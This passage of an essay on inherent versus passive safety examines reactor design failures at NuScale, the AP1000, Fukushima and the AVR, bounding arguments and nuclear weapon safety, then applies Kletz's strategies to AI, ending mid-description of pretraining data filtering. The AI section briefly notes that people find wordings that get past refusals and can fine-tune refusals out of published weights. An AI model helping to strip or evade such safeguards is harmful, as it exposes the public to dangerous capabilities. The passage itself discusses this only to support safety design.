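AP1000s already run commercially in the US and China. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed two at Vogtle in Georgia on 10 February 2012, according to its *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*. Both now operate. The NRC approved nearly 200 amendments to their licences during construction and startup. In October 2026 it renewed its certification of the design, incorporating lessons from Vogtle. The renewal lasts until 2066 but does not permit anyone to build or run a plant, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). China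 operates four AP1000s and is building a version called the CAP1000. One of these, Haiyang 3, finished its tests at operating temperature and pressure in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot tests completed at third Haiyang unit* (2026).

The HTR-PM has been in commercial operation since 6 December 2023. World Nuclear News' *Construction of Chinese HTGR begins* (2026) reported on 6 November that workers had poured the first concrete for a much larger successor at Xuwei in Jiangsu province. The 660-megawatt electric plant will also supply steam to a petrochemical complex. At the HTR-PM's output per reactor, a plant of this size needs about six reactors, so its builders are adding modules instead of enlarging the core.

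In the United States, the NRC (2026) has issued its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reported on 30 September that the NRC had also issued one for a BWRX-300 at Clinch River in Tennessee. The BWRX-300 is a small boiling-water reactor that circulates its cooling water without pumps even in normal operation. Each reactor needs a separate operating licence before it can run.

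## Failures that designers of passive systems did not foresee

NuScale Power designed a small reactor that can cool itself after an accident without pumps, electricity or operators. In 2020, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was reviewing the design, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that this cooling could restart the chain reaction, even if every valve and pipe worked as intended. The reactor's water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons. As the water boiled and condensed, it would separate into water rich in boron and water with almost none. If the water with almost none reached the core quickly, there could be too little boron there to keep the reactor shut down.

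### How the water separates

In each NuScale module, the core sits at the bottom of a tall steel vessel. Water heated by the core rises through a wide central pipe, the riser, then sinks past the steam generators through the surrounding space, the downcomer. A steel containment vessel fits closely around the reactor vessel and stands in a pool of water. The original module produced 160 megawatts of heat, and a plant could have up to 12 of them.

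The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) describes five valves that open between the reactor vessel and the containment vessel for emergency cooling. Three let steam out into the containment, where it condenses on the cold wall, and two let the water back into the downcomer, from which it flows to the core. Cooling works if at least one valve of each kind opens.

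Boron mostly stays behind when water boils. It therefore builds up around the core, while the downcomer fills with condensed water that contains hardly any. A simple model shows how fast this happens. Suppose w tonnes of boron-free water an hour flow into a space that holds V tonnes, mix completely with the water there, and push the same amount out. The boron concentration C then falls from its starting value C₀ as

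C = C₀ × e^(−wt/V)

where t is the time in hours. An hour after shutdown, a 160-megawatt core still produces about 1.6 megawatts, enough to boil 2.5 tonnes of water an hour. If the space holds 10 tonnes, the concentration halves in just under three hours at that rate, or somewhat longer because decay heat keeps falling. The committee estimated that after some accidents the downcomer would need only a few hours to drop below the concentration that prevents a chain reaction.

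The core itself would still be full of boron-rich water, so the reactor would stay shut down until something pushed the diluted water into it. In *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (2020), Shanlai Lu, an NRC engineer who formally dissented from approving parts of the design, traced the oversight to the table in which NuScale had listed and ranked the physical effects that mattered. By his account, NuScale recognised the problem only after it had settled the framework for its analyses. Plenty of water covered the core, which gave the design an ample cooling margin, but the danger became apparent only when somebody asked how much boron that water contained.

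### The committee's objections

NuScale's first proposed fix would have added boron to the returning water. According to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*, this fix needed a series of ten valves to work without fail. José March-Leuba, the committee member who led on the issue, called them "10 single failure points". By June 2020 NuScale had instead put holes in the riser to let boron-rich water flow into the downcomer, and had changed the settings that start emergency cooling.

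The holes solved the problem only until the emergency valves opened. The water level then fell below the holes, and the downcomer began to lose its boron again. The danger would then come from operators adding water to return the reactor to normal. Lu calculated that cold water sprayed into the top of the vessel could draw diluted water through the whole core in less than a minute. Together with the collapse of steam bubbles, this would add about 21 dollars of reactivity. Filling the containment from below could add the same amount over about 15 minutes. For comparison, a large TRIGA pulse adds two or three dollars, although it does so in a tenth of a second.

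To estimate how often this might damage a core, Lu assumed that emergency cooling starts at least once in 1,000 years, that the water holds enough boron to matter during a third of each fuel cycle, and that operators add water wrongly once in 100 to 1,000 occasions. At the higher error rate,

0.001 × 0.33 × 0.01 = 0.0000033

or about three core-damage accidents in a million years of running one module. His published range goes up to 33 in a million. To reach that figure, emergency cooling would have to start about once a century. Lu's "at least" leaves room for this, but he did not work it out.

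His supervisor accepted that NuScale had identified the problem late but rejected most of his conclusions. The NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation* argues that operators would have to take several deliberate steps to restart these water supplies. Doing so at a dangerous moment would count as an operator error, which the standard accident analyses need not cover. The NRC's researchers thought one way of adding water might cause a sudden power surge, but only in highly unlikely circumstances, and they expected water circulating inside the module to prevent it.

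The supervisor may have been right about the odds, but operators could plausibly make this error. They would be adding water to make the reactor safer, and they would have no instrument to show them where the boron was. NuScale's study of accident probabilities had also left out the events that lead to boron dilution, so its very low estimate of risk covered only the dangers its engineers had already listed. The committee said it could not confirm such low figures with confidence.

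On 29 July the committee nevertheless reached a compromise and recommended approval. It found reasonable assurance that operators could run the reactor safely, but wanted any future plant owner to work out a recovery strategy that would not damage the core. In November ACRS (2020) told the NRC that it disagreed with the staff's response to three of its recommendations on boron.

March-Leuba (2020), in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, described three scenarios that, to his knowledge, nobody had fully analysed. All three begin with the water level rising again:

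- Water added to the containment pushes some diluted water into the core, and power returns. Steam bubbles then swell the water in the riser until it spills over the top, which restarts natural circulation and may sweep in more diluted water.
- The core stays shut down while the level rises, but diluted water remains higher up in the downcomer. When the riser overflows, the renewed circulation carries that water into the core.
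- Operators add boron-rich water only to the riser. A pocket of diluted water survives around the steam generators until circulation restarts.

In each case, the reactor's normal cooling delivers the diluted water. March-Leuba added that these were not all the possibilities. He was willing to wait until the rest of the plant had been designed, but wanted the NRC to review the risk thoroughly before licensing a plant.

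NuScale said publicly that it and the NRC had examined the issue closely and found the design safe. Scientific American's *First U.S. Small Nuclear Reactor Design Is Approved* also quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, who doubted that future owners would benefit from a certified design with "safety gaps in it". The NRC certified the original design in 2023.

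### Holes, slots and baskets

By then NuScale had already redesigned the module. The new version, the US460, produces 250 megawatts of heat, and a plant can have up to six. NuScale added more holes and slots at several heights in the riser to let water pass through. NuScale's *Response to SDAA Audit Question* (2023) lists a combined area of about 46 square centimetres for the lowest holes and about 77 square centimetres for each of the four higher groups.

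NuScale also placed baskets of boron oxide pellets inside the containment. When steam condenses on the wall, rails catch some of the water and lead it through the baskets, where it dissolves the pellets. Other rails feed tubes that help mix the water at the bottom. The condensation that would otherwise dilute the downcomer now carries boron towards it, so nobody has to detect the dilution. In his dissent, Lu had called a passive boron supply "a natural extension" of the design.

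The repair still depends on calculation. The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) notes that the calculated margin before the chain reaction would restart was small at its minimum. NuScale had made several pessimistic assumptions, such as that the pellets were larger than the real ones and so dissolved more slowly. The NRC's staff checked the mixing with a detailed simulation of the flow and agreed that the reactor would stay shut down. The committee considered the problem resolved, but asked NuScale to work out how much safety its assumptions added. It also wanted plant owners to show at each refuelling that the margin was sufficient.

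The NRC (2025) announced its approval of the US460 design on 29 May, but a company still needs permission to build and operate one. The cost of the five-year delay between the objection and the approved repair is hard to estimate, because NuScale was also making the reactor more powerful during that time. No NuScale plant was running in the meantime.

### Water that did not come back

Westinghouse made a similar mistake in the AP1000, whose cooling tank stays full only if condensed steam runs back into it through the gutter on the containment wall. In its original accident calculations, Westinghouse assumed that 90% of the water would return, and it described the cooling as lasting indefinitely.

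Westinghouse claimed that the AP1000 reactor's passive cooling would last at least 72 hours. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asked for the evidence in 2011 and found none, and the longest of the original calculations covered only about nine hours. The cooling relies on water that boils out of a tank, condenses on the containment dome and drains back. The ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017) describes several ways this water can be lost. Some drips from the shallow part of the dome, some stays on equipment, and some drains into the basement. If the share that returns drops from 90% to 80%, the tank loses 20% of the water that boils instead of 10%, which roughly halves the time before it runs low.

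Westinghouse built test rigs to measure how water flows down the wall. One obstacle was the girder that supports the containment's crane, a ring of 80 steel boxes with small openings left at the corners for welding. The designers had expected water to run down through these openings, but too little did in the tests. Westinghouse blocked the openings on top and added pipes to carry water from the girder to the gutter. A later review showed that Westinghouse had not accounted for water condensing inside the boxes, so engineers sealed the bottoms and added four more pipes. They also lengthened the lip above the gutter and extended the gutter over two doorways.

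Even with these changes, Westinghouse had to weaken its claim of "indefinite" cooling to "longer than 14 days", based on realistic assumptions. With pessimistic assumptions, operators would need to switch to another method after about seven days. Westinghouse also could not show, with pessimistic assumptions, that the reactor would cool to the original target of about 216 °C and stay there for 72 hours. It therefore accepted a hotter state as safe, reasoning that the fuel and pressure would remain within their limits.

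ONR accepted this correction, which was reasonable because two weeks is plenty of time to bring in water. The changes should have cost little in Britain, where nobody had started building an AP1000. They were harder in the United States and China, where construction was under way, and in China builders had already installed the affected parts.

### A safe position that stopped the cooling

Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi entered an unforeseen state during a real accident. The reactor had two isolation condensers, passive coolers in which steam rises into tubes inside a tank of water, condenses, and drains back to the reactor by gravity. The condensers need no pumps, but the valves in their pipes have to be open.

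A broken condenser pipe would let radioactive steam escape, so the designers installed detectors that closed the valves if the flow was too high. The detection circuit sent the same signal if it lost power. This made the circuit fail-safe for a broken pipe, but the design depended on the plant keeping its control power when it most needed the condensers.

On 11 March 2011 the condensers started automatically after the earthquake. The reactor cooled faster than its operating limit allowed, so operators stopped them and then used only one, intermittently. When the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, the detection circuit lost power and signalled the valves to close. The valves inside the containment were also losing power, so nobody knew how far they had closed. The indicator lights in the control room went out as well.

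The Japanese government's investigation committee found that nobody on the shift had operated the condensers before. For hours, managers at the plant and in Tokyo believed the condensers were working. When some indicator lights came back that evening, operators saw that valves were closed. They opened them, but steam came out only briefly. The fuel melted during the night, and a hydrogen explosion wrecked the reactor building the next afternoon.

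A protective circuit prevented the plant from using gravity to run its condensers during the accident. Working condensers might not have saved the reactor, because their tanks would eventually have needed more water, but they would have given the staff several more hours to find it.

### A core hotter than its operators thought

The German AVR, a small pebble-bed reactor at Jülich, ran from 1967 to 1988 without a comparable accident. Its fuel balls moved slowly down through the core, so operators could not fix thermometers among them and had to calculate the core's temperature.

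In 1986 the operators of the AVR, a pebble-bed reactor at Jülich in Germany, began adding graphite balls that contained wires with different melting points, the highest about 1,280 °C. They checked which wires had melted after each ball passed through the core. In some balls every wire had melted, so parts of the core had been hotter than 1,280 °C, by an unknown amount. Rainer Moormann, a researcher at Jülich, concluded in 2008 that the highest temperatures had been more than 200 °C above the calculated ones. He argued that this heat, and not only poor early fuel, explained why so much radioactive caesium and strontium had escaped into the cooling circuit. Other engineers have attributed much of the temperature difference to helium that flowed around the core instead of through it.

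Negative feedback could not correct this error because it acts on the core as a whole and does not stop one region from running much hotter than the average. The main problems came during dismantling. Workers filled the contaminated vessel with lightweight concrete to hold the radioactive dust in place, and in 2015 they moved the filled vessel, which weighed 2,100 tonnes, to a nearby store.

### How likely is too little flow?

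The AP1000's original gutters are an example of functional failure, in which a passive system does too little although no part of it has broken. Natural circulation is especially prone to functional failure because its driving force is small. Engineers estimate the likelihood of such a failure by comparing what the system has to deliver with what it might deliver.

Suppose a reactor needs a cooling flow of 10 kilograms a second. Engineers expect 14, but they are unsure about the friction in the pipes, the heat transfer and the temperature of the pool. If the possible flows follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the requirement is

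(14 − 10) / 2 = 2

standard deviations below the expected flow. About 2.3% of a bell curve lies further below its centre than that, so the probability of functional failure is about 2%.

In a real reliability study, engineers don't start with a known bell curve for the flow. They first decide what counts as failure, such as fuel above a certain temperature. Then they list the uncertain inputs, give each a range of likely values, and draw a random value for each one. They run a computer model of the plant with those values, repeat the process many times, and count the failures. To estimate a probability of 2.3% to within about a tenth of its value, they need more than 4,000 runs. A detailed model can take hours per run, so they often fit a simpler formula to a smaller number of runs and use the formula instead.

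The answer depends heavily on the engineers' estimate of their own uncertainty. In the table, the required flow stays at 10 and one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Probability of too little flow |
|---|---|
| Expected flow 14, standard deviation 2 | 2.3% |
| Standard deviation only 1 | 0.003% |
| Standard deviation 3 | 9% |
| An overlooked effect lowers the expected flow to 11 | 31% |

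Engineers often have to choose the standard deviation by judgement, because few passive systems have ever operated in a real accident. Effects that the model leaves out are more worrying, because running the model more often cannot reveal them. A second, identical cooling loop would not help much either, because if the designers have misjudged the physics of one loop, they have misjudged the other in the same way. By contrast, two pumps that each have an independent 1% chance of breaking down would both fail only once in 10,000 demands.

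Such a study can still identify which uncertainty matters most, so engineers know what to test. However, it would have missed NuScale's problem if the engineers had defined failure only as too little cooling, because the cooling was sufficient and the danger came from the boron.

### Why regulators also examine the pumps

American regulators respond to this uncertainty by examining equipment that passive plants are designed to be safe without. The AP1000 has ordinary pumps and diesel generators, which are its first line of defence when something goes wrong. Westinghouse does not count on most of them in its formal accident analysis, so they do not have to meet the strictest safety standards.

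The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* explains why the agency oversees some non-safety systems in passive plants. Engineers have little operating experience with passive systems, and the forces that drive them are weak. A check valve that a pump would push open might stick when only the weight of water acts on it. Westinghouse improved the valves and ran large tests, but the NRC concluded that this work had reduced the uncertainty without eliminating it.

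Under this policy, the designer calculates the plant's risk again without crediting the active backups that respond to an accident. The result has to stay below one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation and one large release in a million. If it does not, the designer adds back the active systems needed to meet the limits, and the NRC oversees their reliability. It also oversees active systems that the plant needs to:

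- comply with rules on particular emergencies, such as a power cut or a failed scram
- stay safe after the first 72 hours or after an earthquake
- keep the containment working in a severe accident
- prevent active and passive systems from interfering with each other

Designers can easily overlook the risk that an active backup poses to a passive system. Lu raised this concern about NuScale, where an active water supply could turn a stable passive state into a dangerous one. A backup gives operators another option when passive cooling falls short, but it also creates more combinations for engineers to analyse.

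During the certification of the AP1000, a member of the public complained that the design relied too much on passive systems. The NRC replied in *AP1000 Design Certification* (2006) that tests had shown how the systems would perform, and that stricter availability requirements for certain active backups would compensate for the remaining uncertainty. This reply followed the IAEA's advice not to equate passivity with reliability. But neither the tests nor the backups led anyone to question how much water would return to the tank until ONR asked for evidence five years later.

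### The designers' reply

Designers can reply that the review process worked, because reviewers found the faults in the NuScale and AP1000 designs before any plant was running. Engineers corrected them with holes, baskets, gutters and pipes rather than more alarms. Boron dilution is also a problem in conventional pressurised-water reactors, and March-Leuba recommended an existing survey of it in those reactors as a guide for analysing it in NuScale's design.

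Advocates of passive safety argue that passive plants have fewer ways to fail. *Unique safety features and licensing requirements of the NuScale small modular reactor*, a paper by NuScale staff, presents the design as a simplified version of proven technology. The core and steam generators are in one vessel, so there are no large pipes between them to break. A power cut opens the emergency valves, and the cooling can run for 72 hours without an operator. A pump-driven system needs its pumps, generators, fuel and controls to work throughout the emergency.

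Westinghouse made a similar case for the AP1000 when the NRC questioned what "indefinite" cooling meant. *Draft Responses and AP1000 DCD Mark-ups for Levy Condensate Return RAI Questions* (Waters, 2014) contains the company's draft answers for Duke Energy's two planned reactors in Florida. Westinghouse estimated a chance of about one in a million per reactor-year that the heat exchanger would miss its temperature target and operators would have to switch to draining the tank into the reactor, which is also a passive cooling method.

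The argument is persuasive for known faults. When the NRC's staff multiplied the assumed failure rate of one important set of AP1000 valves by ten, the calculated frequency of core damage only tripled, to about six in ten million years, still far below the limit of one in 10,000 years. But like NuScale's low estimate, this figure covers only the failures that engineers have listed.

The record of corrections is also less reassuring than it looks, because it contains only the errors that somebody found. Two of the four cases here came to light after the reactor had started operating. The AVR's operators discovered their error through an experiment nearly 20 years after startup, and Fukushima's operators discovered theirs during an accident.

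A simpler plant gives reviewers fewer parts and connections to check, which probably makes unforeseen states rarer. But new designs lack the operating history that has exposed problems in older ones. In NuScale's US460, for example, water boiling inside the steam-generator tubes can flow unsteadily at low power and slowly wear the tubes out. NuScale does not expect to prevent this entirely, so operators will monitor the conditions that cause it, count the hours spent in them against a limit, and inspect the tubes. The first module will be the first full test of whether these measures are enough.

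## Why a limit on possible harm needs no list of bad states

A safety analysis covers only the states that somebody includes in it, which is how NuScale's engineers overlooked the diluted water. But if a limit on how much harm a system can do holds in every state, it also holds in the states nobody thought of.

### Listing and bounding

Let S be the set of all states a plant can get into, H(s) the harm it would do in state s, and L the most harm that people are willing to tolerate. A state is dangerous if H(s) is greater than L. Protection by detection then has to meet this condition:

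for every dangerous state s, some sensor reveals s in time and some response makes the plant safe

Inherent safety needs only one number, B, such that

H(s) ≤ B for every s in S

If B is no greater than L, the plant has no dangerous states to detect. An engineer can sometimes prove this without knowing what the plant's possible states are.

A plant with 20 valves, each either open or closed, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible valve combinations. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about two years of nonstop work, and a twenty-first valve would double that. If a team covered 99.9% of the combinations, about 1,000 would remain, and the worst of them could be as bad as any the team had analyzed.

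Suppose the valves surround a vessel that holds 1 kilogram of toxic gas and has no supply connected to it. The vessel can release at most 1 kilogram in any of the 1,048,576 combinations. The same limit holds if a valve leaks, if a fitter installs the wrong one, or if a lorry hits the vessel. Even a complete list of valve combinations would not include these events.

The comparison slightly understates what detection can do, because one sensor can cover many states. A pressure trip responds to every state that raises the pressure, and its designer doesn't have to list them. But the designer assumes that every dangerous state will raise the pressure early enough for the trip to work. That is also a claim about all the states, and usually no law of nature supports it.

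### What a bound requires

Conservation of mass supports the claim about the vessel. For any one substance,

R ≤ M₀ + I + G

where R is the amount that escapes, M₀ the amount in the vessel at the start, I the amount that flows in, and G the amount that chemical reactions produce inside. The bound is 1 kilogram only if I and G are both zero.

Inflow is easier to overlook. If one of the 20 valves leads to a 50-tonne tank, the limit is about 50 tonnes in the half of the combinations (524,288 states) where that valve is open.

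The US EPA defines a plant's worst-case release by the contents of a single vessel or pipe. Owners do not have to add the contents of a second vessel behind a closed valve, or whatever might drain in from connected equipment. This gives emergency planners a workable figure but not a true bound, because somebody can open the valve. Owners may also take account of "administrative controls", according to EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*. A rule against filling a tank more than halfway would therefore halve the official worst case, although the tank could still hold twice as much.

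A limit is more dependable when a physical law sets it. Hendershot cites a recommendation to keep household hot water at no more than 125 °F (about 52 °C), because tap water burns so many young children. That limit is normally enforced by a thermostat, which can fail. The open water jacket described at the start cannot get much hotter than 100 °C, whatever fails.

The hazard also has to be measurable, and a limit on mass does not by itself set a limit on harm. One kilogram of gas released beside a school may hurt more people than ten released in the middle of a large site. The EPA therefore makes owners consider a smaller vessel if its contents would reach further and it is hotter, at higher pressure or closer to the site boundary. To limit harm, an engineer also needs a bound on the harm each kilogram can do, which is usually harder to establish than the limit on mass. This problem disappears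 if the stock is so small that losing all of it would cause no significant damage, which Hendershot describes as the ideal.

Finally, limiting possible harm requires knowing that the substance is harmful. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide and light hydrocarbons, which are variously toxic, corrosive or flammable. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons to remove these dangers. An engineer of the time could have correctly proved that no fault in the refrigerator would set the refrigerant alight, but the proof would not have covered the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. Some newer home refrigerators again use a flammable refrigerant, isobutane, but as little as 120 grams of it.

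### "A specified hazard"

The IAEA's definition of inherent safety has the same limitation. It refers to eliminating "a specified hazard", so someone must first specify the hazard. Elsewhere in its 1991 report, the IAEA calls inherent safety absolute and "deterministic", because an eliminated hazard has no probability of returning. These statements are consistent because the safety holds in every state, but only for the hazards the designer has specified.

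That list is much shorter than a list of states, and chemists can often draw it up from handbooks and laboratory tests before anyone builds the plant. It can still be long, because materials that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. A plant with 30 substances has 435 pairs that might react.

### How much foresight each design removes

The engineering cases so far differ in how much they leave for designers to predict.

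| Approach | What designers no longer have to foresee | What they still have to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination, such as a plant with nothing combustible in it | How a fire might start or spread | The hazards of whatever replaces the old material |
| Reduced inventory, such as the few kilograms Kletz wanted at Bhopal | How the material might escape | How much harm each kilogram can do, and how the stock might grow |
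| Feedback, such as hot TRIGA fuel lowering its own power | What made the power rise | How much reactivity anything could add |
| Passive cooling, such as heat escaping through a reactor's wall | Why the pumps stopped | Whether enough heat will escape, and side effects such as NuScale's diluted water |
| Passive action started by a signal, such as falling control rods | A power cut at the moment of action | Every state in which the signal has to be sent |

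Eliminating a hazard sets B to zero, so nobody has to calculate it. The IAEA's drafters wanted similarly simple definitions, which anyone who understood a system could apply by inspection, because a numerical criterion depends on the assumptions and computer programs used to produce it. Calculating B for a reduced inventory requires at least an estimate of the harm per kilogram. For passive cooling, it requires a model of the whole plant, and the cooling limits the temperature without reducing the radioactive material in the core.

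This order does not show which design is best for a given job. A stock cut from ten tonnes to one may still be lethal, while a well-tested scram may almost never fail. According to system-safety lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, passive safeguards also restrict the designer's choices more than active ones do, and are not always feasible.

### Failures without a probability

Engineers often compare designs by calculating probabilities, but they cannot calculate one for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 safety principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves such as extra strength, designs that fail safely, and procedures such as training. They argue that these methods make more sense given decision theory's distinction between *risk*,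 where people know the probabilities, and *uncertainty*, where they do not, as with unimagined failures.

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) adopt a definition of safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of serious harm. They illustrate inherently safe design with an airship. Its builders could add equipment to stop the hydrogen from igniting, or leave out the hydrogen so that no ignition source matters.

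Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, distinguishes between known odds, as in roulette, and unknown ones. An engineer may know from records how often a familiar part breaks, but has no such records for new materials, complex new software or people's reactions to a design. Drivers with better brakes, for example, have driven faster or braked later. A calculation also cannot easily allow for the chance that it is itself wrong. Hansson applies this reasoning mainly to safety factors and multiple barriers, but he also observes that choosing a less uncertain option keeps risks "within stricter bounds".

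A smaller inventory limits the expected loss even when the chance of an accident is poorly known. If p is the chance in a given year that some unforeseen cause empties a vessel holding a mass M, the expected loss is p × M. Suppose engineers can say only that p lies between one in a million and one in a hundred. For a 50-tonne tank, the expected loss is between 50 grams and 500 kilograms a year. For the 1-kilogram vessel, it is at most 10 grams a year, and even a certain accident would release only a kilogram. Engineers whose estimates of p differ by a factor of 10,000 can therefore still agree to use the small vessel.

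The case for limiting possible harm changes little even if, as some decision theorists argue, people can express any uncertainty as a probability. When an engineer assigns a personal probability to an unforeseen accident, the estimated risk depends much less on that probability if the inventory of hazardous material is small.

Substitution is a bigger difficulty for Möller and Hansson's view, because a new material may look less harmful while its effects are more uncertain, as with chlorofluorocarbons. By their reasoning, keeping a smaller amount of a familiar material may be better than switching to a substitute that looks safer.

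### Nuclear weapons in accidents nobody can list

Designers of nuclear weapons cannot limit the harm a detonation does, because the military wants that harm available on command. American designers instead try to ensure that no accident can meet the conditions for a nuclear detonation.

Limiting the possible harm from nuclear weapons was easy at first, because until the late 1950s crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives and put them together only shortly before use. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, calls these weapons inherently safe until assembled. Designers then began to seal the nuclear material and explosives together, which reduced maintenance and made the weapons ready sooner. From then on, safety depended on switches and on sensors that detected the acceleration or air pressure of a real attack.

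On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. One came down on its parachute, much as it would have in wartime. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts the later findings of Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety design. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation. The sensors could not distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one.

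Sandia's engineers later tested what fires and impacts did to the bomb's parts. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts or stray signals could close switches. Earlier designers had assumed that heat would open soldered joints and that a short circuit would leave the bomb a dud. The engineers filled a room with burned boards to convince their managers and visiting officials of the danger.

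The accident record is too small to show that weapons meet the American standard, which since 1968 has been a chance of nuclear detonation of no more than one in a million per accident. Donnell counts 32 accidents in which a weapon's explosive burned or detonated or radioactive material escaped, and none caused a nuclear detonation. If each accident had carried a 9% chance of one, a run of 32 without any would still occur about one time in twenty. Engineers would have to put about three million weapons through accidents without a nuclear detonation to demonstrate by experiment, with the same confidence, that the standard is met.

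Sandia therefore requires a weapon to be safe in any accident, including those its designers did not consider. It relies on three principles:

- *Isolation*: barriers keep electricity and other energy away from the parts needed for a detonation.
- *Incompatibility*: arming the weapon takes a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate. A switch called a strong link opens the way only for one complex pattern, which the weapon does not store. If it receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently.
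- *Inoperability*: an essential part, called a weak link, fails for good before the barriers do.

In a fire, the weak link relies on a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barriers fail. This material melts first, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time its barriers fail. The designers do not have to know what is burning or for how long.

But the designers do have to know that the fire will heat both the barrier and the weak link. If the flames reached the barrier and left the weak link cool, the barrier could fail first. Sandia National Laboratories warns that a very severe accident environment is not necessarily the most hazardous, and uneven heating could be one reason. The designers also have to think of each kind of damage, such as heat, crushing and electric current, because a part that melts reliably may survive being crushed. They still need a list,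 but it is a short list of physical effects instead of an endless list of accidents, which is a large gain.

No one can show that a single device meets a target of one failure in a million accidents, so engineers combine several. Two subsystems that each fail once in a thousand accidents meet the target together if they fail independently. If a shared flaw defeats both in one accident in 10,000, the combined risk is about a hundred times too high. Weaver accepts that future accidents or studies may reveal such flaws.

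The scheme also addresses only one hazard, nuclear detonation. A crash can still scatter radioactive material, as crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 had already done. The military was slow to accept the scheme because every added safety device might stop a weapon from working when ordered. By 1990, two decades after engineers first recommended it, only half of the stockpile had it.

### First in order, but not alone

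International standards bodies have made the preference for inherent safety a general rule. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, instructs the committees that write safety standards to consider inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users. In Hendershot's lawn mower example, a designer would first consider replacing the blade with a nylon string, then improving the guard, and then adding a warning about footwear.

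ISO/IEC's reason is that built-in measures are likely to go on working, whereas guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. This differs from the argument about unforeseen states and does not address unknown hazards. ISO/IEC describe "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards, and their procedure starts by identifying each one. Their definition of inherently safe design is broad enough to include any design change that reduces risk. A committee could therefore follow the order and make accidents rarer without making the worst possible accident less severe.

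*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the guide priority over more general risk standards because the guide focuses on preventing harm to people. The paper also reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, so protection that depends on such a list has gaps from the start.

ISO/IEC still require guards wherever inherently safe design cannot reasonably remove a hazard or reduce the risk enough. Hansson would keep a second layer of protection even where calculations show it is unnecessary. The builders of the *Titanic* divided its hull into sixteen watertight compartments, thought it unsinkable and fitted lifeboats for about half of those on board. Hansson imagines a new ship with an excellent safety analysis, in which lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they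 would be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong.

An economist could answer that the same money would save more lives elsewhere. They could add that any calculation may be wrong, so Hansson's argument could justify a third layer and a fourth. The argument is strongest where a mistake would be disastrous and the extra layer is cheap, as with many detectors.

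A bound also makes detection easier, because operators can check the bound instead of searching for every dangerous state. A scale under the 1-kilogram vessel would show that gas was flowing in, whichever of the 20 valves it came through. A gas alarm would still be worthwhile to protect workers close to the vessel, but the people outside the fence would not depend on it.

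## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of AI models

AI developers can use all four of Kletz's strategies, although the hazard they face is a dangerous ability instead of a dangerous chemical.

| Strategy | In a chemical plant | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Keep a smaller stock of a toxic intermediate | Leave dangerous knowledge out of the system |
| Substitute | Disinfect water with bleach instead of chlorine | Use a less hazardous kind of system, such as one that answers questions but does not act |
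| Moderate | Store ammonia cold instead of under pressure | Make the system pursue its goal less hard |
| Simplify | Fit valves that go in only one way round | Give the system fewer parts, tools and permissions |

Minimisation is the easiest of the four to test because researchers can train one system on the full text and another on the same text without the dangerous part, then compare them.

The phrase "inherently safe design" already had another meaning in AI. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) used it for models that people can interpret and that rely only on features causally related to the outcome. For example, if doctors usually laid a ruler beside the tumours in the training photographs, a program for diagnosing skin cancer may learn to look for rulers, and then miss tumours at a clinic that does not use them. Engineers who can interpret the model may notice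 the ruler and exclude it. Varshney accepted that such models may be less accurate on ordinary tests. His aim was close to Kletz's, since he wanted to remove a source of harm before anyone knew when it would matter. But he was concerned with wrong predictions, and his method does not stop a model from giving correct answers to dangerous questions.

### Where the knowledge comes from

A language model is a program that predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run it on billions of words or word fragments, called tokens. They adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts each next token better. Any knowledge that improves the predictions can end up in the weights, including how viruses spread and how software attacks work.

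Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning, partly to make it refuse dangerous requests. Refusal depends on the model detecting that a request is dangerous, and people keep finding wordings that get past it. Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the refusals away, and the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model.

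Filtering the pretraining text is like never delivering the chemical to the site. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on models with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted to remove biological knowledge that is relevant to weapons but harmless enough to study openly. Their filter worked in four steps:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the target subject and listed their key terms. The project's web summary, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, puts the list at about 6,000 terms.
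2. A simple program searched more than 400 million training documents for these terms. About 92% contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the target knowledge. The team dropped those above a threshold.
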